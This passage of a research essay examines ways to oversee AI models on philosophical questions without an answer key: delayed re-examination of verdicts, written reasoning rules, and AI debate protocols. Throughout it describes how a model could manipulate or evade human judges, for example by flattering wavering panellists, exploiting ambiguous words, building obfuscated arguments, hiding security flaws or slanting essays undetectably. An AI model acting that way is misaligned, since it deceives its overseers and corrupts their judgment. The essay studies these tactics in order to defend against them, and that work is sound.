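The organizer should also keep the scored model out of the moderation and the briefing, so that it can't find out who is wavering, choose the next topic or wear people down. But then the panel can't ask the model what an ambiguous paragraph meant, and may reject a good argument because of a misunderstanding. One compromise is to collect questions from several panels and have the model answer them once, in writing, with every panel getting the same text. Another is to let a second AI argue the other side,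 as in debate. If a different model moderates, it should preferably come from another developer, because models with similar training may share habits.

These precautions reduce how much persuasiveness varies between the essays the panel sees, but they don't prevent the developer from selecting persuasive essays. Even a partial reduction improves the winner's expected quality, as in the earlier example with 100 essays.

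### Asking a second panel later

A developer can also make the reward provisional. Suppose steering wins a weak essay a favorable verdict worth *G*, and without steering the essay would have earned nothing. A few months later, fresh panels re-examine a share *q* of all verdicts, and they reverse a steered verdict with probability *r*. If the developer withdraws the reward after a reversal, the expected gain from steering is

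G × (1 − qr)

The table gives the part of the gain that remains.

| Share of verdicts re-examined | 20% chance of reversal | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 95% | 92% |
| 50% | 90% | 75% | 60% |
| 100% | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Checking a tenth of the verdicts barely reduces the incentive. Even if the developer checked everything and the second panel caught every case, steering would only earn nothing, which is no worse than honest failure. To discourage it with a small sample, the developer needs a penalty *F* on top of the withdrawn reward. The expected gain is then

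G × (1 − qr) − qrF

With a tenth of verdicts re-examined and a 50% chance of reversal, the penalty has to exceed 19 times *G* to remove the incentive to steer. If second panels also mistakenly reverse 10% of well-earned verdicts, a good essay loses 0.1 × 0.1 × 20*G* on average, or a fifth of its reward. Two panels of twelve can easily disagree by chance, so the model might learn to write cautious essays whose verdicts nobody would bother to overturn.

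This calculation understates the benefit because it treats each essay separately. A reward model trained on the corrected verdicts might learn that panels tend to reverse their approval of a certain kind of essay. It would then give lower scores to similar essays that nobody had re-examined.

How often the second panel reverses a verdict depends on the kind of steering. Flattery aimed at one panellist shouldn't influence twelve new people who read only the essay. But the phrase "received a life" will probably mislead them as it misled the first panel, so the chance of reversal may be close to zero. The organizer can raise that chance by giving the second panel a paraphrase and any objections that critics have published since. The delay gives critics time to find those objections. To test whether persuasion also fades during the delay, the organizer would have to bring back some of the original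 panellists, because the new ones are reading the essay for the first time.

Re-examination suits finished essays better than an AI that takes part in the discussion. The second verdict comes after such an AI's replies, so rewarding the replies for that verdict would bring back the incentive that MONA removes. Farquhar and colleagues make the same criticism of hindsight feedback, which Liang and colleagues used to train their shopping chatbot. A developer could use MONA for live replies and re-examination for essays.

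### Plausibility as a check

Wei Dai's alternative is to use people's approval only to detect errors, which requires another way to train an AI to reason. Carl Shulman describes one in an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Developers would write down rules of good reasoning and train AIs to follow them, much as Anthropic trains its models to follow written principles by having an AI judge whether their answers comply. The developers would then measure which rules help on questions with known answers and apply the best ones to philosophy.

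One of Shulman's examples is to ask whether you would accept the same argument if the interested parties swapped places. For the pig essay, a rule like this could lead an AI to ask whether parents could excuse harming a child in the same way, which a panellist thought of only on the second day. Another example is preregistration, where scientists commit to a hypothesis before seeing the data. Shulman says perhaps half the results in prestigious journals hold up when other researchers repeat the studies, while results from studies that journals accepted based on a preregistered plan hold up much more often. A simple rule can evidently make reasoning more reliable without anyone knowing the answer in advance.

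He adds two safeguards. The rules should be few, because a huge rulebook could contain its writers' favorite answers. Developers should also train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules, and improve the rules until it no longer can. He mentions an early experiment along these lines by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, in which GPT-4 tried to hide security flaws in its programs. The researchers' procedures made some progress against it but didn't catch everything.

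A panel would still read some of the model's essays and flag any it found absurd, but this works as a check only if the developer doesn't use it too often. Suppose the developer trains 100 models and releases the one whose essays the panel likes best. If quality and persuasiveness have equal variances, that model's expected persuasiveness is 1.77, the same as for the best of 100 essays. With only two models to choose from, it would be 0.40. A developer who retrains after every bad verdict is gradually optimizing for the panel's approval again.

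The greater difficulty is that reasoning rules that work on checkable questions may not work on philosophical ones. Bentham's Bulldog discusses a version of Shulman's plan in which AIs differ in how much weight they give to intuitions, or to simplicity compared with fitting the data. The AI that does best on checkable questions then answers the philosophical ones. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that scientific success may depend mostly on finding simple theories that fit the data, while ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

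A commenter on Forethought's site replies that developers should also ask whether the rules seem plausible in themselves, rather than only extrapolating from questions with known answers. That is reasonable, but it makes the choice of rules depend again on what people find plausible. Still, people would judge only a few short rules instead of thousands of essays, so an AI would have much less opportunity to exploit their judgment, provided it didn't write the rules.

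Suppose two sets of rules lead to equally accurate forecasts of elections and experiments. One treats as strong evidence the intuition that a pig loses nothing by never existing, and the other gives that intuition almost no weight. More forecasting questions may never show which set is better, because forecasts don't depend on the intuition. The developer would have to ask people which set is more plausible, so an organizer would again need a panel.

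## Does debate between AIs protect judges when there is no answer key?

If a developer has to rely on a panel, a second AI could help the panel by arguing with the first. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers, and a judge's choice between them sets their rewards. Debate has helped people find answers that experimenters already knew. On philosophical questions, it could bring out objections that an essay omits, but the judge would still have to decide how much weight to give them.

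### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AIs each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge then picks the AI that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one AI's gain is the other's loss. Both AIs may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood.

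The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, an AI that lies will usually lose to one that exposes the lie, and training will favor honesty. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about where to go on vacation. One AI, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. An AI that switches to another answer partway through, such as Hawaii, loses. Alice argues that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. This exchange covers only the passport, but each AI chose the reply most likely to win, so if both are good debaters, it is evidence about all the arguments they could have made.

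Now suppose they debate whether it is wrong to eat an animal that would not otherwise have lived. Alice says it isn't wrong if the animal lived well and died without pain, because it received a life worth having. Bob replies that there was nobody to receive it, and that a pig that never existed would have lost nothing. Alice answers that a pig can still have a good life, just as people can be glad to be alive. Bob says a child could also be glad to be alive, but this wouldn't excuse parents who had the child only to harm it. Alice says that a child has plans for the future and a pig doesn't. If Bob accepts that this is the only relevant difference, the judge is left to decide whether a creature without plans loses much when it dies.

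The twelve panellists took until the second day to think of the parents. Bob might raise the comparison within minutes, because he is rewarded for finding objections that win. The word "received" can raise an essay's score when a panel reads it without a debate, but using the word in a debate is risky for Alice because Bob can easily attack it.

### What the theory assumes

Irving and colleagues support the proposal with a result from complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are for computers. Suppose the judge can only do simple arithmetic and check whether a single number is prime. Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 1,048,576. She states the total and the number in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, she must be wrong about at least one half, and Bob picks out a half she got wrong. They split that half in the same way. After 20 splits, only one number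 is left for the judge to check, and Bob can't win if Alice's total was right.

More generally, Alice can win the case for answering "yes" to a question *q* if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Alice can make a first statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she can make a further statement x₂, and so on until the judge, H, decides "yes". Debates of this form can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks one AI's answer can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

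The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge answers the last small question correctly. The debaters must also be unable to fake what they reveal. Irving and colleagues say it is pointless to debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) relaxes the assumption about computing power. In its version of debate, an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with vastly more. But the debaters have to write out a complete argument that a person could check, which gives up much of the advantage of a short debate. This version also doesn't help a judge who gets the last question wrong. In the debate about pigs, the last question is a moral one, so the debaters can't settle it by showing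 the judge a piece of physical evidence.

Irving and colleagues tested a small version of debate in which an AI judge had to identify handwritten digits from only six pixels of each image. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. Accuracy was only 74.4% when the dishonest debater didn't have to commit to one false digit in advance. An organizer should therefore make an AI state its position on pigs before the critic replies, so that the AI can't keep changing it.

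Irving and colleagues (2018) acknowledged that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. Leike and colleagues asked in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) whether debate's central claim holds for statements that aren't easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than them at persuasion and deception.

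### Early experiments with human judges

The first results were discouraging. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people write arguments for right and wrong answers to hard questions about long passages. Judges who hadn't read the whole passage did no better with these arguments than without them. Adding a round of counterarguments in a second experiment didn't help either.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success with longer debates between people. Their judges saw only the debaters' arguments and chosen quotations from the passage. Other judges heard from a single consultant, who argued for the right answer half the time and a wrong one the other half. Judges were more accurate with debate. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, and their non-expert human judges reached up to 88% accuracy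 on reading questions. More persuasive debaters also led judges to more truthful answers, which is encouraging given how persuasive models have since become.

But in these reading tasks, the passage contained the answer and the debaters had read it, so an honest debater could often win by quoting the right sentence. On a moral question, such as whether it is wrong to eat pigs, a panel can read all the relevant material and still disagree.

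### Judges with strong opinions

The experiment closest to a philosophical debate used claims about COVID-19. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose 68 judges from 650 candidates. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were skeptical of those views. They judged whether claims were true or false, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The 121 claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific papers.

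In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources and taking questions from the judge. In others, a single copy, the consultant, argued for a randomly chosen answer. Each session took about 11 minutes. The table shows how often judges were right before and after the sessions.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
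|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate protected people against a misleading AI by giving it an opponent. It improved accuracy by about 7 points both among judges with mainstream views and among skeptical judges. Debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among the mainstream judges, and about half of that gap arose because the consultant made those judges less accurate. Among skeptical judges, the gap was 4.7 points and could have been due to chance. When the consultant argued for a false answer to a judge who had started out right, the judge stayed right only about half the time.

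Both groups gained equally, which is good news for a panel split between people who eat pork and vegetarians. But debate corrected only a third of the judges who started out wrong and were at least 70% sure, compared with 62% of those who were less than 40% sure. The consultant corrected 42% of the confident ones, though the difference between the consultant and debate could be chance. People tend to hold some moral convictions very firmly, so a debate about pigs may move panellists least where the answer depends on such a conviction.

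The debaters also had evidence to work with. Rahman and colleagues had two language models classify the arguments and found that the most common tactic was presenting conflicting evidence, in about two-thirds of cases. Alice and Bob could use evidence to debate whether pigs make plans, but not whether having plans matters.

Rahman and colleagues also tested GPT-4o as a judge, having it play people with the human judges' backgrounds and beliefs. It was right 78.5% of the time after debates tailored to those beliefs. AI judges would cost far less than a human panel, but without an answer key, a developer couldn't tell whether they were better at judging philosophy.

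### A harder comparison

A consultant that is wrong half the time is a weak baseline for debate, since no developer would knowingly use such an AI. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic baseline, in which the model argues for whichever answer it has chosen. In a pilot, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 about hard questions in law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Half also read one argument for each answer. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, and people who also read the two arguments were right 73% of the time, which isn't reliably different from the model alone. Reading the arguments may have kept people from making the model's answers worse, but there was no sign that it helped them improve on those answers.

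In the main experiment, which didn't involve debate, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each question and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. They became more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it.

Recchia and colleagues don't know of any published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than by hearing a leading model argue for its own answer. They didn't test longer debates, and the models they used are now old. But a developer who has panels read a model's essays is already using this baseline, so debate is worth adding only if it does better. Their results also suggest that panels should hear both sides before they learn which one the model favors.

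All these experiments scored judges against answers the experimenters already had, so they can't show whether debate improves people's judgment of questions without an answer key, such as whether pigs lose much by dying.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes debates they ran between people, mostly about physics problems. By 2020, they had found and countered several dishonest tactics. One was to use a word ambiguously and settle on a meaning later, once it was clear which would help. Their fix for AI debaters is to save a copy of the debater at each statement, so that its opponent can question that copy later. The copy has no record of the debate after that point. If Alice uses "good for the pig" in one sense on page two and another on page nine, Bob can ask the copy from page two what it meant.

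They had no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater makes a long argument that both sides know must contain a mistake, but neither can say where. Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests prove that it has factors, but nobody has found them. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which, and splitting the range further doesn't help.

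The judge can't distrust every argument of this kind, because a dishonest critic can also claim that a long, sound argument has a mistake somewhere. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, almost every step the judge checks will be correct. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong and the judge has time to check 20, the chance of finding the mistake is 2%.

Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying. To construct one, they suggest choosing a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then repeating this many times. Philosophical arguments may be easier to obfuscate than physics arguments, since it is often unclear whether a philosophical step is wrong at all. An honest debater may also know more than it can explain. An experienced philosopher can be confident that a clever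 defence of eating pigs fails before she can name the faulty step, and under these rules she would lose to someone who asked her to point to it.

### Betting on the weak steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by no longer requiring the critic to find the flaw. One AI, Alice the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. The other, Bob the estimator, only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks Bob got wrong, says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. A human judges the small question left at the end. Alice's reward increases with the size of Bob's error, provided she named the right direction.

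Suppose Alice has ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither AI knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is probably off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw among ten more subclaims in the next round, he will be off by about 0.01. Alice can therefore gain very little from an argument whose flaw she can't find.

The disadvantage is that Bob can also defeat a sound argument by doubting every step a little. To guarantee that an honest Alice can win, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require her argument to be stable:

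chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

Here ε is the largest chance of error in any one subclaim, and ρ should be small. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies support the drug has a ρ of 4, however many studies there are. An argument that needs all of its steps is more fragile because a single error defeats it, so its ρ equals the number of steps. With ten steps and a 5% chance of error in each, the conclusion could be wrong half the time.

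The guarantee also assumes that Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and that the human's judgment of the last question counts as the truth. Even if the argument isn't stable, Bob can still win on average against a dishonest Alice, so when the protocol fails, it rejects good arguments rather than accepting bad ones. These results are mathematical, not experimental. A revision dated July 2026 corrects an error in the first version of the main theorem.

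Philosophers often use short arguments in which every premise is necessary. If the case for eating pigs has three such premises and a reasonable person has a 20% doubt about each, those doubts could add up to a 60% chance that the argument fails, and Bob could defeat it even if its conclusion is right. Alice could add more considerations so that no single one is essential, but they may all rest on the same intuition. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper about using AIs to do safety research, warns that existing oversight methods such as debate have no good way to combine evidence that tends to be wrong together.

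### What an opponent won't fix

Debate gives the best protection against omissions and one-sided framing. If Alice describes the pigs' outdoor life and leaves out the slaughterhouse, Bob gains by mentioning it. He can also tell the panel if she flatters a wavering panellist. A word limit would prevent either side from winning by saying more, which accounted for much of the AI's advantage over human persuaders in conversation.

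But Bob mentions a problem only if doing so helps him win. Suppose most panellists assume that a painless death does an animal no harm, and resent anyone who questions this. Bob may have an excellent argument against the assumption, but if making that argument loses more votes than it wins, training teaches him to accept the assumption and argue about something else. The panel then hears two skilled opponents agree on the point that most needed debate.

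Both debaters may also miss the same thing. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) points out that AIs with shared weights, data and training may make more similar mistakes than different people do. In the usual form of debate, Alice and Bob are copies of one model, so this worry applies directly. Using models from different developers would help, though they would still have been trained on much of the same text.

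Some judges won't give up an intuition no matter what Bob says. Irving and colleagues call this belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. Motivated reasoning would make it worse. They suggest taking a majority vote of several judges. If eleven judges each have a 60% chance of being right and make independent mistakes, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. But if a widespread intuition lowers each judge's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 25% of the time. They also suggest training judges, choosing better ones, or finding out which questions people can't judge and avoiding those. In philosophy, avoiding those questions might rule out many that a developer cares about.

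Reasonable people, such as an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian, might disagree forever, but a zero-sum game still rewards one side at the other's expense. Irving and colleagues would let a debater argue that the question can't be settled, and reward it if it makes that case well. Alice might say that people can reasonably weigh a pig's lack of plans in different ways, and Bob would then have to give the judge a decisive reason. But debaters might learn to call every hard question unanswerable. The developer would notice if they did this all the time, but could not tell whether it was justified in a particular case. A simpler precaution is to base the reward on the margin of votes, so that a panel split six to six gives both debaters nothing.

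### Slants that don't affect the score

Hundreds of different essays about pigs might all deserve an 8. A model could always pick one that takes its examples from small, pleasant farms. No single essay would be worse for it, but millions of readers would end up thinking farming is more pleasant than it is. Pfau and Irving's *Unexploitable search* addresses AIs that use this freedom for a hidden purpose. Its example is an AI that gives researchers sound advice about which experiments to run but consistently fails to mention problems the researchers have overlooked.

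Pfau and Irving propose a different game. Bob secretly chooses a trait to object to, such as using only small farms as examples. Alice writes an essay without knowing which trait he chose, and she wins if it doesn't have that trait. If it does, Bob can still win by writing a similar essay that scores about as well without it. Alice's best strategy is to vary everything that the score leaves open. With unlimited computing power, she would choose evenly among all the high-scoring essays. They assume that every harmful essay has a harmless one near it with a similar score, in which case at least half of Alice's essays would be harmless.

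That guarantee is weak, and they describe it as only a first goal. One commenter argued that Bob could also object to harmless traits, which might push a well-behaved Alice into writing harmful essays half the time. The commenter would rather keep the AI's writing close to what a careful human would write. Pfau and Irving's side replied that harmless essays should greatly outnumber harmful ones, so varying them wouldn't do much damage. They report no experiments that could settle this.

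Another limitation of using the game with a panel is that it discourages slants that don't affect the score, but not slants that the panel rewards. If the word "received" noticeably raises an essay's score, Bob can't match that score without the word, so Alice can keep using it.

### When judges make the same mistakes

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, tries to make debate work with judges who make systematic errors. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which. One debater, Bob, may overrule the judge's answers, as long as he would do so on no more than that share of all questions. His opponent, Alice, wins only if her argument still holds after he has done so. If she has five reasons and any three are enough, her argument holds even if she loses two. But if it depends on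 a single intuition about plans, Bob can overrule the judge on that and win.

A commenter pointed out that Bob may have too much power. The questions that matter in any one debate are a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so if Bob hears the topic before choosing which answers to overrule, he could pick every answer about pigs and stay within his limit. The proposal also acknowledges a problem in the other direction, which is that skilled debaters may lead the judge to strange questions that people rarely face. People could be right about 99% of ordinary questions and still wrong about most of those.

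The same commenter asked how anyone could measure ε for questions without known answers. One reply was that bigger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which would provide a rough estimate. For example, a developer could count how often a two-day panel overturns a quick judge's answer. But this would miss any mistake the panel fails to correct, and a developer using considered judgments most needs to know about those mistakes.

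### Testing debate without an answer key

Without an answer key, a developer can still measure how much a panel's verdict depends on things that shouldn't affect it, but not how often debate leads the panel to the truth.

One of these is the debaters' skill. Suppose a panel votes eight to four for eating pigs after a debate between last year's models, and another panel votes nine to three against it after a debate between this year's. The first verdict may have depended on Bob's failure to find a good reply. A developer should put more trust in verdicts that stop changing as the debaters improve. *Can we trust the judge?* describes a tougher test, from Buhl and colleagues, which keeps Alice fixed and trains only Bob. Alice's argument passes if Bob still can't turn a panel against it after practising against her.

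A well-trained Bob might also turn panels against good arguments. The same post suggests borrowing from signal detection theory, which separates people's ability to tell two things apart from their general readiness to say yes. The organizer would mix in arguments that specialists agree are sound or agree are flawed. If Bob gets panels to reject 70% of the flawed arguments, he has helped them judge if they reject only 10% of the sound ones, but has mostly made them suspicious if they reject 60%. The first version of LMCA, with 951 rated critiques, could supply some of this material. These controls need agreed answers only for individual arguments, not for the question about pigs.

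The organizer should also swap sides. Let *m* be the number of votes a position gets from an average debater, and *s* the votes that the first model adds through greater skill. The position then gets

m + s votes when the first model defends it

m − s votes when the second model does

If the case for eating pigs gets nine votes out of twelve when one model argues it and five when the other does, *m* is 7 and *s* is 2. Rewarding the first model for its nine votes would partly reward it for being the better debater. Each debate needs a fresh panel, and the organizer should average over several panels, because small panels also differ by chance. If the debaters are copies of one model, the organizer can swap who speaks first. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the honest debater won 90.4% of the time when it went second and 87.4% when it went first.

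Swapping sides doesn't remove the panel's own preferences, because *m* includes them. If two of the seven votes come from people who simply like pork, those people will vote for the same position whichever debater defends it.

Finally, independent panels should reach similar verdicts, as they should without debate. Debate allows a stronger version of this test, because each panel can hear a separate debate on the same question instead of reading the same essay. One Alice might say that the pig "received" a life, while another never uses the word. If panels agree after hearing different arguments, their agreement is less likely to come from a single phrase. The panels could still share a mistake, so some should come from places where vegetarianism is common. If those panels reach a different verdict after equally good debates, more debate may not resolve the disagreement.
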